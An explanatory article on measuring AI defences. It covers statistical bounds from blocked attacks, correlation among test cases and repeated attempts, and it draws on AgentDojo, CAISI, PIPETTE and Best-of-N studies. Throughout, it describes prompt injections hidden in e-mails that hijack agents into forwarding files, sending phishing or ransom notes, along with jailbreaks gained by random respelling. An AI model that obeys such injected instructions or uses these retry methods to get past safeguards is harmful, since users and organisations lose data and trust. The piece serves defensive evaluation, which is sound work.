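# One-shot attack sets and persistent attackers: what a thousand blocked attacks show about an AI defence

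## What separates a one-shot attack test from a persistent attacker?

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, follow instructions in ordinary language, so anyone who can write can try to misuse them. Developers therefore add defences, such as extra training, a standing instruction, a filter on inputs or outputs, or a check on an action before the system takes it. To find out whether a defence works, testers attack it by hand or with a program, a practice known as red-teaming. Often they run a fixed set of several hundred or a thousand attacks, trying each one once, and count how many succeed. Real attackers can try again after a refusal and change the attack as they go. Whether a defence that does well on the fixed set will also hold up against them depends partly on statistics and partly on how people and programs find attacks that work.

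### Two kinds of attack, and how testers score them

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the user is usually the victim. The outsider hides instructions in material that will be read by an AI agent, which is a language model with tools that let it send messages, move files or make payments. The agent then carries out the instructions as if its user had given them. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, trace this weakness to the way an agent takes in text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved e-mail reach the model as one continuous sequence, distinguished only by markers in the text, and the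 model is likely to follow an instruction wherever it comes from.

Suppose a company runs an e-mail agent that reads its employees' mail, answers routine questions and sends messages for them. An outsider e-mails one employee and hides in the message an instruction to forward a confidential file. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent reads the hostile message along with the rest. The company defends against this with a filter on incoming mail and an instruction to the agent to ignore any commands in the mail. Before release, testers combine 20 ordinary office tasks, 10 things an attacker might want and 5 ways of wording the attack into 1,000 cases. They run each case once, and the defence blocks all of them.

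The company and its figures are invented. Its 1,000 cases cover only 200 scenarios, each worded five ways. A scenario is one combination of target system, legitimate task and attacker's goal.

The judge of whether an attack succeeded may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains. Judges differ in what they count as success and in how often they are wrong, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out for jailbreak tests. Success is often easier to judge with agents, because a successful attack leaves a trace. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used framework for testing agents, has a program inspect the simulated mailbox or bank account after each run. It doesn't use a model as judge because an injection good enough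 to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. But automatic checks can also be wrong. They sometimes failed in a red-teaming competition that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues organised and described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), and human judges had to rule on appeals.

The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attacks that succeed. It needs a denominator every time. Imagine an attacker who makes ten attempts at each of the company's 200 scenarios and gets through exactly once in 100 of them. Counted over attempts, the ASR is 100 out of 2,000, or 5%. Counted over scenarios it is 50%. Both figures are correct. The scenario version for $k$ attempts, ASR@k, is

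$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts on scenario } i \text{ succeeds}\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of scenarios and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers routinely compare success rates that measure different things, and they offer a medical parallel: nobody would judge two treatments by setting the two-year survival rate of one against the three-year survival rate of the other. A one-shot rate beside a rate after hundreds of attempts is a comparison of that sort.

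### Where a thousand cases come from

A test can produce many attack cases by combining a much smaller number of tasks and goals. AgentDojo's first version has four simulated workplaces, each with a list of ordinary user tasks and a list of attacker's goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace. The office suite, with e-mail, calendar and files, gives 40 × 6 = 240 cases. The Slack suite gives 21 × 5 = 105, travel booking 20 × 7 = 140 and banking 16 × 9 = 144, for a total of 629. For their main comparison of models, Debenedetti and colleagues used one attack template throughout, a message that names the model and the user and tells the agent it must do the attacker's task before the user's. The 629 cases therefore come from 97 user tasks, 27 attacker's goals and one template.

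The set has since grown to more than 900 combinations, by Hofer and colleagues' count. Much of the growth came from new goals for the attacker. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists 14 goals for the office suite, which makes 560 pairings in that suite alone. This version still supplies only the one template.

An attack's wording has a large effect on its success rate. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a version of the template that used no names succeeded in 45.8% of cases, while one with a wrong name for the user or the model succeeded in about 23%. They also tried four wordings and found that picking the best one for each case raised the success rate by about another 10%. A set with one template therefore covers a fairly wide range of tasks and goals but hardly any variation in wording. A filter that recognised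 only that one message would block all 629 cases. Debenedetti and colleagues called fixed attack sets unsatisfactory for testing defences, because a defence that stops any specific attack is very easy to build. They meant AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add attacks adapted to each new defence. Nasr and colleagues report that several teams have since tested their defences on it, but that the attacks that come with it are static and existing defences quickly beat them.

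Jailbreak testers multiply test cases in much the same way. They take a list of harmful requests and apply a set of transformations to each one, such as adding a phrase at the end or changing the text encoding. A hundred requests and ten transformations make a thousand cases.

A language model can also write the cases. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025), a generator model produces a batch of attacks and a judge scores the target's response to each. Testers usually try each attack in such a batch once and record success or failure. The paper calls the result "single-try ASR" and recommends running each attack many times instead, because the target's answers vary from run to run. Generated cases presumably differ more in wording than copies of a template, though one generator may well repeat the same few ideas.

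The third source is people, who wrote the 1,000 prompts for Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a public leaderboard that the company retired in January 2025. Ten full-time red-teamers tried direct requests, fiction, appeals to authority and other tactics. They wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch, without targeting a particular model. A colleague who had not seen any model's responses then selected the prompts for the set, removing duplicates and weak entries. Scale AI limited each prompt to a single message for simplicity, although its red-teamers had experience with longer conversations. The leaderboard ranked models by how many prompts drew a seriously harmful response.

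These precautions make sense for a ranking. If the red-teamers had worked against one company's model until they broke it, their prompts would have been unfair to that model and uninformative about the others. But an attacker does work against one system until it breaks, so the precautions that make the comparison fair also remove adaptation from the test.

All these collections can serve as one-shot attack sets. The testers fix the cases in advance, try each one once, and don't change later attempts based on earlier results. Such sets take few resources to run, are easy for others to rerun, and give every system the same cases, which probably explains much of their popularity.

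### Trying again, and learning from the refusal

A persistent attacker keeps going after a refusal. Unlike a one-shot attack set, this attacker may try again and may learn from what happened. Discussions of defences often merge these two differences.

A hostile e-mail that fails once can succeed when sent again, even if the attacker has learned nothing, because a language model's output varies from run to run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this effect on agents running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, attacks with five different goals succeeded 57% of the time on average when staff tried each once. After 25 attempts at each, with no changes to the attacks, the average success rate was 80%.

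The same team also studied learning, working with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed new attacks for this particular model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and held back others for the measurement. On the held-back tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The repetition and learning experiments started from different success rates and used different attack goals, so they don't show which matters more, but each raised the success rate a lot without the other. Because the new attacks were developed on different tasks from those used in the measurement, the result also shows that an attacker can sometimes learn on one task and then attack another in a single attempt.

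How much an attacker can learn from each attempt depends on how much of the result they can see. In the automated attack of Hofer and colleagues, the attacking model received a numerical score after each attempt, the agent's full reply and a record of any tools the agent had tried to use. An outsider who writes to the company's e-mail agent may get no answer. Nasr and colleagues point out that an automated search that receives only "success" or "failure" cannot distinguish a promising attempt from a hopeless one, and so becomes in effect a random search.

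These two distinctions give three automated tests. A one-shot test allows neither retrying nor learning. In blind repetition, the attacker retries with the same attack or a random variant, without using anything that earlier attempts revealed. In a search attack, the attacker uses the target's responses to choose the next attempt. Each attempt submitted to the target is a query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make per scenario.

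| Test | Can the attacker retry? | Do earlier responses shape the next attempt? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot attack set | No | No | ASR over cases |
| Blind repetition | Yes, up to *k* attempts | No | ASR@k over scenarios |
| Search attack | Yes, up to the query budget | Yes | ASR over scenarios at that budget; queries to first success |
| Human red-teaming | Usually | Usually, but it varies by person | ASR over attempts, or share of scenarios that anyone broke |

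The imaginary company has run only the test in the top row, which took 1,000 runs. Sending each of its 1,000 e-mails 25 times would take 25,000. A search would keep the 200 scenarios but drop the five fixed wordings. For each scenario, a program would write an e-mail, observe what the agent did with it and write another, until one worked or the program reached its query limit. Nasr and colleagues allowed their own search 800 queries per scenario. With that limit, the company's search could take up to 160,000 runs, so it is easy to see why testers are reluctant to go beyond the top row.

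Human red-teaming differs somewhat from automated tests because people do not follow one procedure. Nasr and colleagues' competition drew more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it dealt with their text, then revise the text and submit it again. They were searching for a working attack as an automated program would. But the organisers also warn that many entries in an open competition may come from beginners, or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly, perhaps with a script. CAISI helped to analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. Such a total mixes learning and blind repetition in proportions that nobody controls, so a success rate over all attempts reflects the contestants as a group more than the best attacker among them.

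### An earlier round with image classifiers

Researchers had already found a gap between fixed and adapted attacks on image-recognition programs. These attacks use adversarial examples, pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the program gives the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting such pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacks were made without taking it into account. When they aimed the same attack algorithm at the defended program, it succeeded every time, and the pictures needed only about 10% more alteration. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven worked by disrupting the signal that attack programs follow.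 With attacks built to get round this, they defeated six completely and one in part. By 2020 nearly all researchers proposing new defences were testing them against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence in question. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past all thirteen defences they chose, often because the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. These attackers mostly had full knowledge of the program they were attacking, unlike a stranger writing to an e-mail agent, so their results are better evidence that fixed tests mislead than that outsiders can easily break a defence. Nasr and colleagues think research on language models is repeating the error of relying on fixed tests, and they support this with successful attacks on twelve recent defences, most of which had originally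 reported attack success rates near zero.

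## What does it show statistically when a defence blocks a thousand attacks?

The imaginary company tried 1,000 attacks on its e-mail agent and none succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero. How high it could be depends on how many attacks the company tried, how similar they were and how the testers obtained them.

### From zero successes to an upper bound

Suppose to begin with that the cases are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the others, and that every attack has the same probability $p$ of success. One attack then fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ attacks in a row all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 1%, a clean run of 1,000 would be a freak event, with a chance of about 1 in 23,000. If $p$ were 0.1%, a clean run would happen 37% of the time. The company can therefore rule out a rate of 1% but not a rate of 0.1%. By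 convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean run 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this gives 0.299%. A defence with a higher true rate would have had less than a 5% chance of blocking every attack, which is what "95% confidence" means here. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.3%. That probability would also depend on what one believed before the test.

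The bound is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is almost exactly $-p$. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in more than 30 patients. At 30 patients the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, and at 1,000 the difference is negligible. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, applies the rule to drug trials, where a side effect that nobody sees in 1,000 people could still have a rate of up to 0.3%.

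The usual error bar on a model's test score is uninformative when no attack succeeds. Its standard formula is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $n$ is the number of attempts, so it is zero whenever $\hat p$ is zero, however small the test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out this problem and recommends other intervals, including the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one, whose width stays above zero in this case. For 0 successes in 1,000 attempts, their upper limits are 0.38% and 0.37%. These are slightly above the 0.3% given by the rule of three because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

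All of these figures also depend on the judge detecting every successful attack. If the judge misses half, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

### The next thousand attempts

A rate of 0.3% may sound negligible, but it is a rate per attempt, and attempts are cheap. An outsider who sends ten hostile e-mails to each of 100 employees has made 1,000. If the true rate is at the bound, three of those e-mails succeed on average, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

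$$1-(1-p)^{1000} = 1 - 0.05 = 95\%.$$

This result follows because the bound is defined as the success rate at which 1,000 attempts all fail 5% of the time. To lower the worst-case chance of any success in the next 1,000 attempts to 5%, the company would have needed to test the defence against about 58,400 independent attacks and block them all.

The 95% is pessimistic, because it treats the highest rate the test doesn't rule out as the true one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. A company that wants a best estimate has to average over all the values $p$ might have, which requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each value was before the test.

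The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which gives every rate from 0 to 100% equal weight. The probability that $k$ attempts in a row all fail is then the average of $(1-p)^k$ over all values of $p$, which works out at $1/(k+1)$. After $n$ failures, the probability that the next $m$ attempts fail as well is

$$\frac{1/(n+m+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

With $n$ and $m$ both 1,000, the chance that the defence blocks all of the next thousand attacks is 1001/2001, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the equivalent result for programs that control aircraft, trains and power stations. An observer with no prior belief who sees a program run for some period without failure should give it even odds of running that long again without failure.

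But a uniform prior is an odd description of what anyone believes about a defence. It puts the chance that fewer than one attack in a hundred gets through at 1%. Other priors give very different answers:

| Belief before the test | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts, before the test | The same chance after 1,000 blocked attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 99.9% | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100% | 98% | 29% |
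| Confidence equal to having already seen 9,000 blocked attacks | 10% | 9% |

The two priors meant to express ignorance give results that differ by 21 percentage points. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes this kind of conflict between such priors. The confident observer's belief hardly changes.

The prior matters so much because a clean run helps distinguish high failure rates from low ones but barely helps distinguish between low rates. A defence that lets through 1 attack in 10,000 passes the company's test 90% of the time, and one that lets through 1 in 100,000 passes it 99% of the time. Passing is therefore almost no evidence for one rate over the other, although the first defence will fail ten times as often. It leaves the relative weight the observer gave to those two rates almost unchanged.

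Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and ask what an observer must have believed beforehand to conclude that it will more likely than not run for a million hours. In their example, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting that long, so nearly all of the final confidence was there before the test. They add that such beliefs need evidence of their own. For AI defences, an obvious source of that evidence is the record of earlier defences that also passed their tests.

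The calculations so far give every attempt the same chance of success, which poorly describes an attacker who keeps returning to one weak scenario. They also treat the 1,000 cases as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence.

### Fifty versions of the same e-mail

Imagine a test set with 20 attack templates and 50 variants of each, again 1,000 cases. If a filter recognises a template, it will probably block most of the 50 variants, so the second variant adds less information than the first and the fiftieth adds very little. Let $m$ be the number of cases per template and $r$ the correlation between the outcomes of two cases that share one. A correlation of 0 means that the outcome of one variant says nothing more about the next, and a correlation of 1 means that all 50 always succeed or fail together. The variance of an average over $m$ such cases is $1+(m-1)r$ times what it would be for independent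 cases. Dividing by that factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the 1,000 cases are equivalent to $1000/(1 + 49 \times 0.5)$, or about 39, independent cases. The upper bound for 39 cases is a little over 7%, about 25 times the original figure.

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of cases | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
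|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

For example, a defence that fits the third row might have a blind spot for about 14% of all possible templates and let through slightly more than half of the variants of those templates. Overall, 7.5% of attacks would succeed. If testers pick 20 templates at random, there is a 5% chance that none of them is in the blind spot, in which case all 1,000 attacks fail.

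The formula was derived for averages, so it is only approximate for a run in which every attack was blocked. The beta-binomial, a standard model for outcomes that vary from group to group, gives 3.3% instead of 7.4% for the same correlation. Both figures are more than ten times the bound for independent cases.

The cases in the company's own set overlap in both scenario and wording. Grouped by scenario, they form 200 groups of 5, and a correlation of 0.5 within groups leaves 333 effective cases and a bound of 0.9%. Grouped by wording, they form 5 groups of 200, and the same correlation leaves 10 effective cases and a bound of 26%. The company could hardly justify ignoring the overlap in wording, since wording made such a difference to the success rate in AgentDojo's original tests.

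Correlations of this kind are common in model testing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions, and compares them with ordinary standard errors on three well-known tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the set is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. MGSM puts 250 school mathematics problems into several languages to make 2,500 questions. Its ratio was 1.88, equivalent to about 700 independent questions and a correlation near 0.3. A jailbreak set that applies ten transformations to each harmful request has much the same structure. The ratio for the third test, also about reading, was only 1.10, so the size of the effect is hard to guess in advance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results,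 implements these methods.

The remedy fails when no attack succeeds. Miller's formula estimates the correlation from how outcomes in a group deviate together from the average, and after 1,000 failures every outcome equals the average. The clustered standard error is also zero. This result is equally compatible with $r = 0$ and $r = 1$, so testers cannot tell whether they have 1,000 effective cases or 20. They could run the same attacks on the agent with its defence switched off, where some should succeed, and see whether the successes cluster by template. That would give a rough value for $r$, though the defence may well change it. For example, a filter that looks for particular phrases would probably make variants of one template succeed or fail together more often than they did without it.

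### When 7,132 attacks trained a weaker defence than 4,282

Developers also use successful attacks to train models to ignore the instructions hidden in them. If many of the attacks are rewordings of one another, a large collection might train a model little better than a small one. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with two programs for generating injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it whenever one works. The researchers ran both against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairings and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

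The team then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 pairings from AgentDojo. They used a fixed set of attacks and two search attacks, none of which had appeared in training, and scored each copy by whichever of the three did best against it. Attacks succeeded in 47.5% of the pairings against the copy trained on 7,132 injections, and in 27.5% against the copy trained on 4,282.

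He and colleagues think that repetition explains at least part of the gap. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it can keep earning rewards by rewording it. To check, they had a language model identify the strategies behind each successful injection, and they catalogued these strategies as the collection of injections grew. They then scored from 0 to 1 how well the catalogue accounted for a separate set of attacks. A program that kept finding new strategies should have produced a rising score, but RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stalled or fell early in the run.

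The team's own program, PIPETTE-Red, gives an extra reward for a successful attack that the catalogue cannot explain. Its score rose to about 0.6. It also produced the largest of the three collections, with 8,299 injections. Attacks succeeded against the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on these in the same way in 20% of the pairings, so a large collection did no harm in itself.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the headline gap, 19 pairings against 11, comes from a small test. The researchers, He and colleagues, repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a simpler training method. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in two of those three further comparisons, by one pairing and by two, and the stronger defence in the third, by one pairing. On Llama the two collections were also almost the same size. The evidence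 that more attacks can train a worse defence therefore comes mostly from a single comparison. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has checked their catalogue scores against human judgement, and that they have not shown lack of variety to be the sole cause. There is better evidence for the more modest finding that thousands of successful attacks can contain few distinct ideas, which is the finding that matters for counting blocked attacks.

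The complete PIPETTE defence combines the varied collection with a training method that makes the model check, before acting, whether each action serves the user's request. The two search attacks could make up to 250 and 248 attempts on each of the 40 pairings. They broke between 0 and 10% of pairings on the three models tested, compared with 7.5% to 92.5% on the same models before this training. The researchers deliberately picked pairings that simple attacks had already broken on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, which made the test harder than a random selection would have. However, the model writing the attacks was small, with 4 billion parameters, and the team accepts that a larger budget might break more. Because there were only 40 pairings, even the best result, no successes, leaves an upper bound of about 7% on the true success rate, assuming the pairings are independent.

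### The testers' attacks and the attacker's

Even if the company had 1,000 fully independent cases, its bound would apply only to further attacks from the same source. Miller states the assumption openly: the questions in a test are a random draw from a larger, unseen population of questions. That population is fairly easy to imagine for school mathematics. For an attack set, it consists of whatever these testers might have written, using these templates, in the month before release, and an outsider's e-mail is not part of it.

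Engineers who test safety-critical software met this problem long ago. They call the mix of inputs a program receives in use its operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of that mix if the results are to predict reliability in operation. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) offers a partial solution for conventional programs, adjusting the reliability bound according to how often each segment of code runs under the new profile. It is hard to see an equivalent for a language model, which runs largely the same calculations whatever the input.

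A tester probably can't avoid this problem by using attacks harder than anything an outsider would send. That approach works for physical structures, where a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will also hold a car. Littlewood and Strigini explain that it rarely works for software. It requires a quantity like weight, where a system that survives a large amount will also survive a small one, but software failures come from particular and often obscure combinations of inputs. Prompt injections seem to behave in the same way. E-mails can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, so a defence that stops an elaborate attack may still let a plain one through.

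An attacker makes the problem worse, because ordinary users don't choose their inputs in order to cause a failure. Write $D(x)$ for the probability that the testers' method produces attack $x$, and $p(x)$ for the probability that $x$ succeeds. The test estimates

$$\bar p = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x),$$

an average weighted by the testers' habits. The attacker wants an $x$ with a high $p(x)$ and has no reason to care how likely the testers were to write it. Take a wording that the testers' method would produce once in 10,000 cases and that works every time. It contributes 0.01% to the average, far below the 0.3% bound, and a test of 1,000 cases would miss it 90% of the time. The bound can be perfectly correct while an attack exists that never fails.

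The static tests in *PIPETTE* provide a real case with far larger numbers. They ran five ready-made attacks on the same 420 AgentDojo pairings of an agent's task with an attacker's goal. Qwen3.6-27B, with no added defence, blocked all 840 attempts with two of the attacks. By the rule of three, that would put the attacks' success rate below 0.4%. But AgentDojo's own attack template succeeded in 29% of the same pairings, and the remaining two attacks in 27% and 33%. The effect was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B after training with PIPETTE. It blocked all 1,680 attempts with four of the attacks, for a nominal bound of 0.18%, but the fifth succeeded in 2.1% of cases. In both experiments the tasks and goals stayed the same while the wording of the attack changed, and changing the wording is about the easiest thing an attacker can do.

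## What changes when the attacker can simply try again?

An outsider whose e-mail fails on Monday can send it again on Tuesday. Suppose this attacker learns nothing from failure, and every attempt at a given scenario has the same probability $p$ of success, whatever happened before. As with a run of independent test cases, $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

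$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 1%, this comes to 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000.

The expected value of ASR@k is the average of this expression over all scenarios, each with its own $p$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that putting the average $p$ into the expression generally gives a different answer, and the difference can be very large.

### Three defences that all score 1%

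Three imaginary defences each have a one-shot ASR of 1%. Against the even defence, an attack has a 1% chance of working in every scenario. Against the all-or-nothing defence, it always works in 1% of scenarios and never works in the others. The patchy defence lies between these extremes. Its values of $p$ follow a beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and an average of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, the average is 1%, but $p$ is below 0.1% in about two thirds of scenarios and above 10% in about 2% of them.

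When $p$ varies in this way, the number of successes per scenario follows the beta-binomial distribution, and

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j} = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Each factor in the product is the probability that the next attempt fails, given that $j$ attempts have already failed. These factors creep towards 1, because a scenario that has resisted many attempts is probably a hard one. Against the patchy defence, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. After 99 failures in the same scenario, the hundredth has a chance of 0.1/109, or 0.09%.

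| Attempts per scenario | Even defence | Patchy defence | All-or-nothing defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | 1% |

No one-shot test, however large, can distinguish between these defences. A scenario picked at random and tried once succeeds with probability equal to the average of $p$, which is 1% for all three. A thousand such cases would produce about ten successes against each defence, with the same spread around ten.

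For a given average $p$, ASR@k is highest for the even defence, where all scenarios share the same $p$, and lowest for the all-or-nothing defence, where each $p$ is either 0 or 1. This is because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises. Even if the e-mail company's 1,000 cases are independent, an average rate just below the 0.3% bound would be compatible with an ASR@100 anywhere from 0.3% to 26%.

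Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, report a real pair of defences that differ in this way. They tried each of 100 harmful requests 100 times on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. SAGE, a defence that has the model itself assess each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of attempts. A separate classifier that screens requests stopped only 95.6%. Yet 12 requests got through SAGE at least once, compared with 10 for the classifier. The classifier's failures must have been concentrated on a few requests, since the same failure rate spread evenly would have let nearly all 100 through at least once, while SAGE's much rarer failures were spread more widely.

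### Two ways to spend a thousand queries

Testers limited to 1,000 queries might try 1,000 scenarios once each (a wide test) or 20 scenarios 50 times each (a deep test). We assume they draw the scenarios for either test at random from the same large population.

| | Even defence | Patchy defence | All-or-nothing defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide test: expected successes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wide test: standard error of the average $p$, in percentage points | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
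| Deep test: expected scenarios broken, out of 20 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Deep test: standard error of the average $p$, in percentage points | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The wide test gives a good estimate of the one-shot rate but no information about how that rate varies between scenarios. The deep test estimates ASR@50 directly, though roughly. If the attack breaks 8 of the 20 scenarios, the estimate is 40% with a standard error of 11 points, which is precise enough to tell the even defence from the all-or-nothing one. But the deep test estimates the one-shot rate less precisely than the wide test, because attempts at the same scenario are correlated, just as 50 variants of one template carry less information than 50 unrelated attacks. For a beta distribution, the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. This is 1/11 for the patchy defence, so the deep test estimates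 its one-shot rate only about as precisely as 183 independent attempts would.

A deep test can also miss a serious hole. There is an 82% chance that its 20 scenarios include none of the all-or-nothing defence's weak ones, whereas the wide test would almost certainly find some. Trying 500 scenarios twice each would be a compromise. On average, both attempts would succeed in 0.05 scenarios for the even defence, 0.5 for the patchy one and 5 for the all-or-nothing one.

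The comparison comes out differently if no attack succeeds. A clean wide test puts the average $p$ below 0.3%, so ASR@50 can't exceed $1-0.997^{50}$, or 14%. A clean deep test puts ASR@50 below $1-0.05^{1/20}$, which is also 14%, because both bounds reduce to the same expression. The 50 repeats therefore give no tighter a bound on ASR@50 than the wide test, and they bound the one-shot rate only at 14%, compared with 0.3% for the wide test. Repetition helps once some attacks succeed. A team that expects a clean result learns more from new scenarios, if it can find them. The e-mail company has only 200, and inventing another 800 would probably cost more than rerunning the old ones.

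### Repeated attacks on agents

In hijacking tests that CAISI published in January 2025, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each try, the probability of one failing all 25 times would have been less than one in a billion, yet a fifth of the attacks did. For an attack to have even odds of failing 25 times, its chance of success per try, $p$, must be below 3%. The 57% was therefore an average over attacks that usually worked and attacks that hardly ever did, so it doesn't describe either group well.

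Part of the variation came from the attackers' goals. The tests had five goals: sending a harmless e-mail to an unknown address, downloading and running a malicious program, passing on a login code, sending a personalised phishing e-mail to everyone the user was meeting that day, and a long sequence in which the agent sent the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleted the originals and e-mailed the user a ransom note. The success rate was high for the malicious program and low for the file theft. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because an average also doesn't show how much the goals differ in harm. A rare theft of the user's largest files may matter more than a frequent harmless e-mail. The success rates for individual goals also changed significantly when attacks were repeated.

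In a separate experiment, new attacks written by the same staff raised the success rate on office tasks from 11% to 81%. These attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments, so an outsider may not need to know much about a company's system before sending it malicious e-mails.

### Ten thousand tries at a jailbreak

Blind repetition had already worked well against chatbots. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) describes a program that randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, submits the result, and repeats this until the model gives a harmful answer or the budget runs out. The program doesn't use refusals to choose its next change. The team ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with up to 10,000 attempts at each.

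Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. That rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and 78% with 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%. Newer models have long replaced these, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the experiments also showed how repeated attempts work. On GPT-4o, 500 altered versions broke 56% of requests, 22 times as many as 500 repeats of the original wording. When the team resubmitted successful text prompts, they worked again only about 30% of the time, so success was partly a matter of luck.

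The results also show that $p$ varies between requests. Requests that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on others, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate followed a simple curve,

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx aN^{-b},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and the attack. A relationship of this form is a power law. When the success rate is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of requests still unbroken, so the curve describes how slowly that remainder shrinks. From the first 1,000 attempts on text, the team could predict the result at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

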